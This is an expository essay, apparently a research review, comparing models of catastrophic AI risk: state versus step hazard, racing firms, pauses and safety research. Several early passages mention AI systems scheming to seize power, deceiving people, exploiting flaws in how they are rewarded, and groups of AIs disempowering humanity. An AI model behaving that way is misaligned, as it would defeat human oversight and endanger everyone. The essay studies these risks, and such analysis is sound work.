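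Developers may also face more than one critical try. Carlsmith notes that developers who succeed once might then build an even more powerful AI. If ten successive generations each carried a 5 percent risk, the total risk would be about 40 percent.

### Warnings from weaker systems

Critics of the argument mostly accept that some failures would be final, but dispute how much people can learn before one happens. Carlsmith mentions catching AIs in attempts to take over as one way to learn. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising under similar conditions with less at stake. The comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 post quote earlier replies from two other alignment researchers. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks suggests that AIs may try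 to deceive people before they are good at it.

Yudkowsky replies that a project can include many small recoverable failures and still be a single attempt. France could lose individual battles in 1940 and learn from them, but it could not rebuild its defences after losing the war. In his view, showing that researchers will learn something does not show that they will learn enough. Several commenters conclude that the disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones.

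The shape of the risk function determines how much it matters what share of safety work on weaker AIs carries over to stronger ones. Suppose researchers accumulate 200 units of safety by working on weaker AIs. If the threshold is known to be 100, they are safe if 60 percent of that work carries over and doomed if only 40 percent does. If the threshold is instead log-uniformly distributed between 10 and 1,000, the risk is 35 percent if all of the work carries over, 50 percent if half does and 85 percent if only a tenth does. People who are unsure of the threshold should therefore expect partly transferable work to reduce the risk somewhat, even if they accept every step of Yudkowsky's argument.

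Partial credit can also depend on how an AI fails. One commenter observes that failed alignment might produce an AI that schemes to seize power, or one that merely exploits flaws in how people reward it, which may not be fatal. If half of all alignment failures were nonfatal in this way, even a completely unprepared world would face a 50 percent risk, and the jump in risk at the threshold would be half as high. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case that it is more than 98 percent likely.

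Carlsmith also questions whether the critical moment has to arrive. An AI's chance of taking over depends on everyone else's strength as well as its own abilities, so better defences would raise the capability threshold. He thinks people should try to keep any single AI from ever having a decisive advantage. It would be harder to stop a group of AIs from gaining one together, because people may need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check.

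A group of AI systems might disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power separately. If this took a long time, people could notice the early attempts and respond before the later ones. The danger would then build up over time, and a hazard rate would describe it better than a single test.

### Pacing a race along a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model too, crossing the threshold creates a continuing hazard rather than an immediate catastrophe. Their paper came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

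The speed of safety progress, g, is fixed. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed. Its rival's development at full speed reduces that growth by β, which is smaller than α. Development has no direct cost. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore all other harm. Each firm can see the other's capability and the safety threshold.

Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing, for two firms level with each other at the threshold, means advancing exactly as fast as safety does, which carries no risk. Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it alone. If the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant, λ, the results are:

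| Hazard rate above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not |

When the hazard varies with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

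Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms move from pacing to racing, each firm's profit growth rises by 10 percentage points a year, so the lower cutoff is a hazard of 10 percent a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 20 points, so the upper cutoff is 20 percent.

At a hazard of 18 percent, the firms could end up either pacing or racing. If they discount future profits at 25 percent a year, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing 4.3 times. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless should race too, because slowing down gives up 20 points of growth and avoids at most 18 points of hazard. Racing for five years would carry a 59 percent chance of disaster.

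A lower hazard can thus make disaster more likely. At 9 percent a year, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and ten years of racing would carry a 59 percent chance of disaster. At 21 percent, the firms can pace in complete safety, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. This assumes the firms know the true hazard. If they believed it was 9 percent when it was 21, they would race at the higher hazard.

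Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But firms already above the threshold may not wait for safety to catch up, because their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. In the example with a hazard of 18 percent, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 1.8 years, but would race if safety needed longer. Delay is attractive only if the threshold is close enough to reach, as with a one-off threshold.

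Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, so a firm can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about nine years if the hazard is 18 percent, but only 1.4 years at 12 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track firms' internal research could shorten the delay.

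The firms' knowledge of the threshold matters even more. Pacing exactly along it leaves no margin for error, so if both firms slightly overestimated the safety stock, they would stay just above the threshold indefinitely. If the hazard jumps to 18 percent a year at the threshold, that error would create an 83 percent chance of disaster over ten years. The same error would add very little risk if the hazard rose gradually from zero.

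## Risk per month or risk per advance

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms above the safety threshold face a risk every year they stay there, even if they have stopped developing. In Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, the danger comes from building a stronger system, and a developer who waits ten years before building it still faces that danger once. Gan has separate terms for these two kinds of risk and credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

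State hazard builds up with each month spent at a capability level. For example, the longer developers keep an AI system in use, the more chances it has to act against their intentions. Step hazard builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes, and covers the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. The launch risk in McAleese's model is also a step hazard, because it comes all at once with the superintelligence.

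Suppose AI advances by ten equal steps in capability, over either 40 months or 10 months. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for a hazard of 0.01 per month and for a hazard of 0.02 per step.

| | 40 months | 10 months | 40 months plus a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard, 0.01 a month | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Step hazard, 0.02 a step | 18% | 18% | 18% |

With the state hazard, the cumulative hazard, H, is 0.4 in the slow takeoff and 0.1 in the fast one. With the step hazard, H is 0.2 at any speed. A pause adds twelve months of state hazard, which raises H, but adds no step hazard. It can reduce risk only if people use the time to make the later steps safer, or if they never take those steps.

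A commenter on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post that presented the first draft of his growth model, compares this to walking or running through rain. A runner spends less time under the falling drops. But if the drops hung motionless, the runner would hit as many as the walker.

### Adding up the risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that has only state hazard. The hazard rate, λ, depends only on the level of technology, A. A includes protective technologies, such as vaccines, as well as dangerous ones, so λ can rise or fall as A grows.

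H is normally a sum over time. But if technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so we can add up the same hazard level by level. Let v be the speed of progress, dA/dt. Crossing a small range of technology, dA, takes a time of dA/v, and therefore

H = ∫ λ(A) dt = ∫ (λ(A) / v) dA

Each level A adds λ(A)/v to the total hazard H, where λ(A) is the hazard rate at that level and v is the speed at which the world passes through it. Faster progress raises v and leaves λ(A) unchanged, so H falls. If v doubles at every level, H halves. Bostrom made the same point informally in 2014.

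The formula also shows where speed matters most. Suppose each of the ten steps takes four months, with a hazard rate of 0.01 a month during the first five steps and 0.03 during the last five. H is then 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which gives a 55 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking the first five steps four times as fast lowers the chance to 48 percent, while speeding up the last five by the same factor instead lowers it to 30 percent.

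If state hazard is the only risk, the best plan is to rush through the most dangerous stretch. The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite, because it expects extra time late in a takeoff to improve safety a lot. The state-only model rules this out by assuming that extra time at a given technology level cannot make that level safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the argument to their simulation, in which civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from 2024 onwards. If technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, the annual hazard rate would jump from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The leap would also skip ten years of exposure, which would have added 0.011 to the cumulative hazard, and so raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. People at the time might still conclude from the higher annual rate that the leap had made the world more dangerous.

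The leap has to be permanent for this to work. If technology jumped ahead and later fell back to its old path, the world would spend extra time at the more dangerous level without skipping anything. Similarly, a setback to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate for now, but the world would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If H is infinite without any acceleration, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to long-term survival, because catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration can help by making H finite. In the version of the model where a planner chooses how much to spend on safety, the simulation's parameters imply that the hazard rate falls as t^(−0.8) if technology grows as the fourth power of time, which is too slow for H to be finite. If technology grows as the sixth power of time, the hazard rate falls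 as t^(−1.2) and survival is possible.

### Counting to a date or to a milestone

The result that speed lowers state risk depends on counting risk up to a given level of technology instead of up to a given date. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.002 a month for each step already taken, rising from zero to 0.02 over the ten steps. Up to the tenth step, H is 0.4 in the 40-month takeoff and 0.1 in the 10-month takeoff, as before. If we count to month 40 in both cases, the fast takeoff also includes 30 months at 0.02 a month, which raises its H to 0.7. Its chance of catastrophe is then 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for the slow takeoff.

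Counting risk up to a milestone makes sense if reaching it ends the danger. Otherwise, the fast takeoff only brings the most dangerous period forward. This was part of the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. One commenter pointed out that faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years of one of his graphs. Another agreed that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth may come too late to matter.

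Counting over an infinite future also has a drawback, because it treats all certain catastrophes alike, however soon they come. In the version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model where the planner accepts a permanent hazard of 0.5 percent a year, civilisation lasts an average of 200 years. If technology had stopped at a level with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the average would be 10,000 years. Catastrophe is certain in both cases, but most people would care about the extra 9,800 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

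### When safety keeps to the calendar

The result that speed lowers state risk assumes that safety and technology speed up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard rate is A·x, and the safety index, x = (1 + t)^(−2), depends only on calendar time. Speeding up technology from A = (1 + t)^0.5 to A = (1 + t)^1.5 raises the cumulative hazard, H, from 2 to infinity.

Adding up the risk by technology level shows why. The table compares the two paths as they pass A = 10, with time in years.

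| | A = (1 + t)^0.5 | A = (1 + t)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which A reaches 10 | 99 | 3.6 |
| Safety index, x | 0.0001 | 0.046 |
| Hazard rate, A·x | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| Speed, dA/dt | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| Hazard per unit of technology | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The fast path crosses this level about 65 times as quickly, but it arrives so early that the hazard rate is 464 times as high, which makes the crossing about seven times as dangerous. Until A reaches about 2.3, the time saved has the larger effect, so the fast path is safer. After that, the extra danger from arriving early keeps growing relative to the time saved.

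The infinite result comes from an extreme acceleration, but a milder one also raises the risk. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.75, H is 4 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 86 to 98 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.25, H is 1.33 and the chance falls to 74 percent. Stopping technology at its starting level lowers H to 1 and the chance to 63 percent, because the safety index keeps improving.

Stopping makes catastrophe certain in the model where the hazard rate depends only on technology, but it is the safest of these options in the counterexample. Both have state hazard and no step hazard, so we need to know not just which kind of hazard AI poses but also whether safety would keep improving if capability stood still.

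### An exponent for speed

To allow for step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term for the speed of progress. Leaving policy aside, the hazard rate becomes

λ = f(A) · v^ζ

where f(A) is the danger that belongs to each level of technology and ζ (zeta) is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when speed rises by 1 percent. Dividing by v and adding up over technology levels gives

H = ∫ f(A) · v^(ζ − 1) dA

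Doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard of crossing a given range by 2^(ζ − 1). Going faster therefore reduces the risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is 1, and increases the risk if ζ is above 1. The next table shows the effect of shortening a 40-month takeoff with an H of 0.2, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, to 10 months.

| ζ | Hazard rate is multiplied by | H in the 10-month takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
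|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.8 | 55% |

When ζ is 0.5, the faster takeoff doubles the hazard rate but lowers the total risk, because it takes a quarter of the time. A rise in monthly risk during rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that the speed increases total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret ζ by treating each advance as an experiment. If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other. If ζ is above 1, running them at once is more dangerous, for example because two new AI systems could interact in ways that nobody had tested, or because people might have to deal with two accidents at the same time.

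### Russian roulette

The economist Chad Jones used the case of ζ = 1 in a 2016 model of technological risk that resembles Russian roulette, and again in a 2024 model of AI risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe these models, a given proportional increase in technology carries the same hazard however quickly it happens, just as the chance of surviving a given number of trigger pulls doesn't depend on how quickly they follow one another.

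Suppose each doubling of technology adds 0.035 to H. Twenty doublings then carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, whether they take about 690 years at 2 percent annual growth or about 140 years at 10 percent. Stopping permanently after ten doublings would reduce the chance to 30 percent. In Jones's model, a planner whose utility flattens fast enough eventually stops, because the benefit of becoming richer no longer justifies the risk of another advance.

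Bostrom's later image of an urn illustrates the same point. Each new technology is a ball drawn from the urn, and a black ball destroys civilisation. If people would eventually draw the same balls anyway, drawing faster can bring a black ball sooner but doesn't make drawing one more likely. A slowdown therefore reduces this kind of risk only if it leads people to leave some balls in the urn for good.

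Real technologies probably pose both kinds of hazard. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the step hazard has a ζ of 2 and equals 0.04 a month at a speed of one step a month. For ten steps,

H = 10 × (0.01/v + 0.04v)

H is 0.5 both at one step every four months and at one step a month. The safest speed is one step every two months, where H is 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. Going slower increases state hazard by more than it reduces step hazard, and going faster increases step hazard by more than it reduces state hazard.

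If the state hazard were smaller, the safest speed would be lower, but it would be zero only if the state hazard were zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this as a general result in their 2025 version, in a passage that 2PM quotes. The result is an argument against stopping forever, but it does not show whether AI is advancing much faster than the safest speed.

### How policy changes the effect of speed

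The effect of speed also depends on how society reacts to it. When progress speeds up and ζ is above zero, the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has more hazard to remove and so gives up more consumption. Once the planner has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly the sacrifice lowers the hazard and γ how quickly the utility of consumption flattens. With the β of 2 and γ of 1.5 from their simulation, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 5. Before the planner starts paying for safety, the limit is still 1.

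If ζ is 2, doubling the speed without a policy response quadruples the hazard rate and halves the exposure, so the total risk of crossing a given range, measured by H, doubles. With the response, the hazard rate rises by only 32 percent while the exposure still halves, so H falls by about a third. To achieve this, the planner has to cut consumption by 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts, and it is hard to imagine a government doing that during an AI boom.

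Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates one advantage of doing things quickly. In the formula, a given sacrifice reduces the risk from every experiment under way by the same proportion, so running two experiments at once requires one period of sacrifice, while running them one after the other requires two. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak from any number of laboratories, but wrong for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. For AI, a method of detecting intrusions might protect many systems at once, while tests of a new model's behaviour have to be repeated for each model.

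They conclude that speed has an ambiguous effect on step risk, and that a good policy response can make the effect more favourable. They don't claim to have shown that speed usually lowers this risk.

### Would a thousand-year halt be dangerous?

In Aschenbrenner's first draft, the hazard rate depends on levels of production, so if growth stopped, the hazard rate would stay constant and H would keep rising. One commenter asked whether this was plausible if growth stopped for a thousand years. The commenter expected the hazard rate to fall to nearly zero and stay there, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies.

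The commenter also considered the opposite extreme, in which all growth happens in an instant. State hazard would have no time to accrue, so the draft implies almost no risk, but the commenter thought that a world that suddenly acquired every future technology would be in great danger. Both of the commenter's intuitions fit a step hazard, for which a faster takeoff would compress the hazard curve into less time and make it taller, leaving the area under it about the same.

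Someone replied that stopping growth would not remove nuclear weapons, climate change or the risk of engineered pandemics. The commenter started from Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19 percent chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Removing the risks from future AI and unforeseen technologies, and some of the risk from pandemics, left between 0.3 and 4 percent a century. Over a thousand years, that adds up to between 3 and 34 percent.

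A later reply conceded that the hazard rate also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", which the draft left out. But it pointed out that most of Ord's 19 percent comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Its guesses, made for the sake of argument, were that the present hazard might be about 1 percent a century and that, if most of that comes from existing weapons and an unstable climate, stopping growth might only lower it to 0.8 percent.

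On those guesses, a thousand-year halt carries a risk of about 8 percent, which is less than the 19 percent from another century of growth. But if growth then resumes and the postponed century is just as dangerous, the total risk is 25 percent. The halt brings the total below 19 percent only if a thousand years of preparation cut the later hazard by more than about 38 percent. That seems easy to achieve with a thousand years of safety research, but it would be hard if research stopped along with growth.

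In *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a forum post written in consultation with Trammell, Ben Snodin defends making risk depend on levels. He imagines a tenfold increase in spending on AI development, with only a fifth of the money going to new capabilities and the rest to very expensive checks that prove the new code does exactly what its developers expect. Spending would rise very fast, but he doubts that risk would rise at all. He thinks people fear speed mostly because they imagine production growing before anyone has developed and installed the matching safety measures.

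If he is right, a modeller can represent much of the danger of speed without ζ, by using state hazard and calendar-paced safety as in the counterexample. Fast progress is then dangerous because capability becomes high while safety is still low. This explanation works better for dangers that people can prepare for than for a black ball, whose danger nobody recognises until someone has drawn it. Checks on the code would also miss a danger that the developers had not thought to specify.

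The next post in the series, *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, suggests testing a version of the model in which risk depends on how fast technology changes. But it also argues that ideas on paper do no direct damage, and that a civilisation could safely know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI if it never built them. For AI, knowledge and use may be harder to separate. Developers often learn what a system can do by training and running it, so the experiment itself can be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides give building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of step hazard.

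The boundary between the two hazards is also less clear than the definitions suggest. If a flaw in a new AI system would nearly always cause a catastrophe within the first month of use, the hazard technically accrues with time, but using the system for a year is hardly riskier than using it for two months. Over a takeoff with several months between systems, this hazard therefore behaves like a step hazard.

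### Gan's mixed hazard

Gan includes both kinds of hazard in one formula:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−Z)

F is his capability index. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly hazard of operating a system at capability level F. The step hazard, k(F), is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of capability growth, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate. Protection, Z, reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

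Without any protection, the cumulative hazard splits into two parts:

H = ∫ (h(F) / (dF/dt)) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed affects only the state part of the risk. With the hazards from the ten-step example, 0.01 a month and 0.02 a step, the chance of catastrophe is 45 percent if the ten steps take 40 months and 26 percent if they take 10. An instantaneous takeoff would still carry an 18 percent chance, because it would include all ten steps.

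The speed term has an exponent of 1, as in Jones's models, so going faster does not increase the step hazard per advance. A modeller who thinks rushed training runs are more dangerous would need a higher exponent. Using one protection factor for both hazards is another simplification. Better security around deployed systems might mainly reduce the state hazard, while better methods for predicting a new system's behaviour might mainly reduce the step hazard.

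In his main scenario, Gan assumes that state hazard and step hazard each contribute half of the hazard at full speed. No data support this split over any other, and it affects the model's estimates for every other speed. Suppose the 40-month takeoff has a 45 percent chance of catastrophe without protection. The chance for a 10-month takeoff is then 14 percent if all the hazard is state hazard, 31 percent if the split is even, and still 45 percent if it is all step hazard.

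## How accumulated safety research lowers the hazard

In Gan's formula, protection (Z) multiplies the whole hazard by e^(−Z), so each unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining hazard. The hazard never reaches zero, and each halving takes the same amount of protection but removes less danger than the one before. If the hazard rate starts at 0.08 a month, the first halving lowers it to 0.04, and the third lowers it from 0.02 to 0.01.

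This pattern would make sense if safety methods worked like independent filters. If each new test caught half of the dangerous flaws that earlier tests missed, three tests would leave an eighth of the flaws and ten would leave about a thousandth. But real tests may miss the same flaws. If every test relies on reading an AI's stated reasoning, misleading reasoning defeats them all, and the tenth test adds much less protection than the first.

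The formula allows for this, because any fall in the hazard amounts to multiplying it by e^(−Z) for some Z. The real assumptions are about how fast Z grows with effort, whether it can grow without limit, and whether protection gained on one system carries over to the next.

### From an exponential to a power law

If every year of research adds the same amount to Z, the hazard falls exponentially with effort. Alternatively, research may get harder as the easy ideas run out, so that only each doubling of total effort, E, adds the same amount. Then

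Z = β ln(E/E₀)

e^(−Z) = (E/E₀)^(−β)

This is the power law from the growth models, with effort as the safety stock. With β = 1, halving the hazard ten times requires total effort to grow 1,024-fold, whereas in the exponential case it takes only ten times as much effort as halving it once.

While effort is growing exponentially, however, the power law and the constant rate can look identical. If total effort doubles every six months and β is 0.75, Z grows by about 0.087 units a month, almost the same as Gan's constant rate of 0.086. The two diverge once monthly effort levels off. Three more years of research at the same monthly effort add about 1.2 units under the power law, which lowers the hazard to 29 percent of its earlier level, and 3.1 units at the constant rate, which lowers it to less than 5 percent.

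Gan assumes that how fast a lab learns about safety depends partly on the share of its computing power that it gives to safety, so a lab with eight times as much computing power learns no faster from the same 5 percent share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab also learns by studying the systems it has deployed. The other half grows with the safety share but has diminishing returns, so raising the share from 5 to 100 percent makes total learning only 2.74 times as fast.

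### A floor that research cannot remove

Some of the hazard may be out of reach of safety research. For example, someone might deliberately use an AI system to cause a catastrophe after switching off its safeguards, or a developer might ignore methods that others have published. If a fraction f of the original hazard is irreducible, protection multiplies the hazard by

f + (1 − f) · e^(−Z)

The table starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard (H) of 1.386, and applies the same protection throughout.

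| Protection, Z | Risk with no floor | Risk if a tenth of the hazard is irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13% |

With a floor, unlimited research leaves H at 0.139, a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. The first unit of protection lowers the risk nearly as much as it would without the floor, but the last four units in the table lower it very little. Lowering the risk further would require something other than safety research, such as restricting who can use the most dangerous systems.

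### Turning two judgments into a rate of learning

Gan derives his rate of learning from judgments by the AI Futures Project. In the project's worked example, a full-speed, 18-month takeoff carries a 75 percent risk. A regime that caps each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, lowers this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. H falls from 1.386 to 0.511, which takes almost exactly one unit of protection.

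To get a monthly rate, Gan also needs to know how long that unit takes to build. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan therefore treats the whole regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, the lab keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, and its total computing power does not grow. It then follows its original path with the extra protection. If research adds m units of protection a month, the two judgments require

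0.00235 · (1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386 · e^(−12m) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard of operating the existing system during the pause, which starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as protection builds up. The second is the hazard of the original takeoff, reduced by the protection gained during the pause. Solving for m gives 0.0861, so each month of research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.0861) = 0.917, a reduction of 8.3 percent. A year of research lowers the takeoff hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, while operating the existing system during that year adds 0.018.

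That figure comes from running one forecasting group's illustrative judgments through one author's model, which has not been peer reviewed. The AI Futures Project, which did not describe its regime as a pause, expects it to push companies towards safer but more expensive designs, closer monitoring, and withdrawing any system they catch misbehaving. These changes could lower the hazard without new research. If they accounted for half of the unit of protection, a month of research would remove only about 4 percent of later hazard.

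The result is also sensitive to the project's round estimate of 40 percent for the risk under its regime. The same calculation would give 5.8 percent a month if that estimate were 50 percent, and 11 percent a month if it were 30 percent.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) lists which of the model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project and which he assumed. Among other things, he assumed the 5 percent safety share and put three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range. Some changes to the inputs matter little. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months, for instance, lowers the fitted rate only from 0.086 to 0.084.

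The overall level of risk does not affect the rate much either, if we assume that the pause cuts H by the same proportion at every level. A year's pause that lowers a 75 percent risk to 40 percent would then lower a 25 percent risk to 10 percent. The same proportionality appears in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which studies a plan to move computing power from customers to safety research. The plan lowers a 75 percent risk to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent, and H falls by about 48 percent in both cases.

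The productivity of research matters much more. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. The pause lowers the 75 percent risk by 55 percentage points at the fitted rate, but by only 21 points at a quarter of that rate. Across the ten versions of safety research that he tests, none of which has a floor, the reduction ranges from 21 to 68 points.

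### When another month of delay helps

A pause adds state hazard now in exchange for more protection later. According to Gan's condition, a short delay lowers the total risk if

m · A > w

Here A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

At the start of Gan's full-speed takeoff, a month of research reduces later hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, while waiting that month adds only about 0.002. By month 17, A has fallen from 1.386 to 0.66, so a month of research reduces later hazard by 0.057, while operating the system that exists by then adds 0.18 a month. A pause at that point would therefore increase the risk, even though nearly half of the danger is still to come.

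Pausing stops being useful at month 15.9 if the lab does its usual amount of safety research. That point comes at month 16.7 if the lab moves its computing power for capability research into safety, and at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers.

This result seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's preference for extra time late in the takeoff. They differ partly because Gan's main scenario leaves out help from smarter AIs and keeps safety research equally productive throughout, and partly because of the split it assumes between state and step hazard. If all the hazard were step hazard, w would be zero and a pause would help at any time, as long as researchers were learning something. An early pause would still help more, because it would protect more of the takeoff.

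Under exponential protection, the condition also implies that if the first month of a pause is worth taking, so is every later month, because research reduces A and w at the same rate during the pause. Gan shows that, among the pauses he compares, the one with the lowest risk is always either no pause or the longest that the rival allows. With no rival, a very long pause at the start would lower the total risk to about 3 percent, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from waiting.

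This would change if research could remove at most nine-tenths of the hazard ahead and nine-tenths of the hazard of standing still. Waiting would then add at least 0.000235 a month to H, however much research had accumulated. With Gan's other numbers, the best pause would last about 71 months and leave a 17 percent risk.

The condition assumes that the lab resumes at its original pace. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the lab may catch up quickly afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the lab later spends less time at the dangerous levels. But Gan notes that Bostrom lists this "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. If step hazard per advance rose with speed, catching up could add more risk than it removed.

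### Launch models with the same trade-off

Gan credits the comparison between safety gained and exposure to Bostrom and to Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligence. In Binder's model, all the AI risk falls on the launch date. If p is the chance that the system is aligned and μ is the annual rate at which other dangers, such as nuclear war, destroy humanity, launching after T years succeeds with probability e^(−μT) · p(T). Waiting improves the odds as long as

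(dp/dt) / p > μ

The launch risk, q = 1 − p, falls exponentially at a rate r. The best time to launch is when q reaches μ/(μ + r). If r is 0.1 a year and μ is 0.001, that level is about 1 percent, which takes 39 years to reach from a starting risk of 50 percent.

A government that sees a 1 percent annual chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of 9 percent, a level reached after only 17 years. Risk compensation is therefore possible here too. If a new safety method lowers the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government may launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

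This condition is a version of Gan's. The cumulative hazard of a launch is −ln p, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of research lowers that hazard by more than μ. But the danger of waiting comes from existing AI systems in Gan's model and from everything except AI in the launch model.

The risk functions also differ, because research halves the probability of catastrophe in the launch model but halves the cumulative hazard in Gan's. One halving reduces a 2 percent risk to about 1 percent in both models. It reduces a 95 percent risk to 47.5 percent in the launch model, but only to 78 percent in Gan's. When the danger is very high, early research therefore lowers the risk much more in the launch model.

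Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He also models catastrophe as a one-off risk that safety progress lowers over time. But he judges the timing by the interests of people now alive, so waiting also does harm, because some of them will die before superintelligence could help them.

Under the launch formula, if 1 percent of those people died each year and r were 0.1, they would accept a launch risk of 9 percent instead of 1 percent, without counting any improvement in their quality of life. Bostrom counts such improvements and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

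That conclusion does not tell us which launch date minimises existential risk, a question that Bostrom set aside for future work.

Bostrom also favours a later pause than Gan's main scenario does. For many parameter settings in his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. In Gan's terms, this could make sense if a system that isn't fully deployed poses little danger and researchers learn much more from studying it than from its predecessors. Gan tests what happens when safety research becomes more productive, and gives as his reason that a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's model.

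### Whether early knowledge protects later systems

In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge gained on the first system protects the last system just as well. He also tries a version in which this knowledge fades as capability rises, so that only half of what researchers learn at the start of the takeoff still protects the final system. Knowledge does not fade during a pause, because capability is not rising.

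He then looks for the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety. After the pause, the lab follows the rest of its original path. In each row of the table, the risk without the pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research over the takeoff | Knowledge retained | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
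|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling productivity does not delay the best pause when all knowledge carries over, because productivity rises with capability, which rises slowly at first. By month 9.2, research is only 22 percent more productive, so the pause would add 2.7 units of protection instead of 2.2.

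The extra half unit would reduce H after that date by 0.055. But pausing at the start would have avoided 0.077 of the hazard from the first nine months, and a pause at month 9.2 adds 0.026 more to H than a pause at month 0. Waiting therefore adds almost twice as much to H as it removes.

If half the knowledge fades, the later pause has a second advantage, because its results come closer in time to the final system. A pause at the start leaves 1.1 units of extra protection for the final system, which lowers that system's hazard to 33 percent of its original level. A pause at month 9.2 leaves 1.55 units, which lowers the hazard to 21 percent. This larger reduction outweighs the added risk from leaving the early months less protected.

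The best date to pause moves by nine months, but choosing it lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points compared with pausing at once. Losing half the knowledge has a much larger effect, raising the risk after an immediate pause from 15 to 30 percent when productivity triples. A government unsure how well early research carries over would therefore lose little by pausing too early, but it could be badly wrong about how much the pause would lower the risk.

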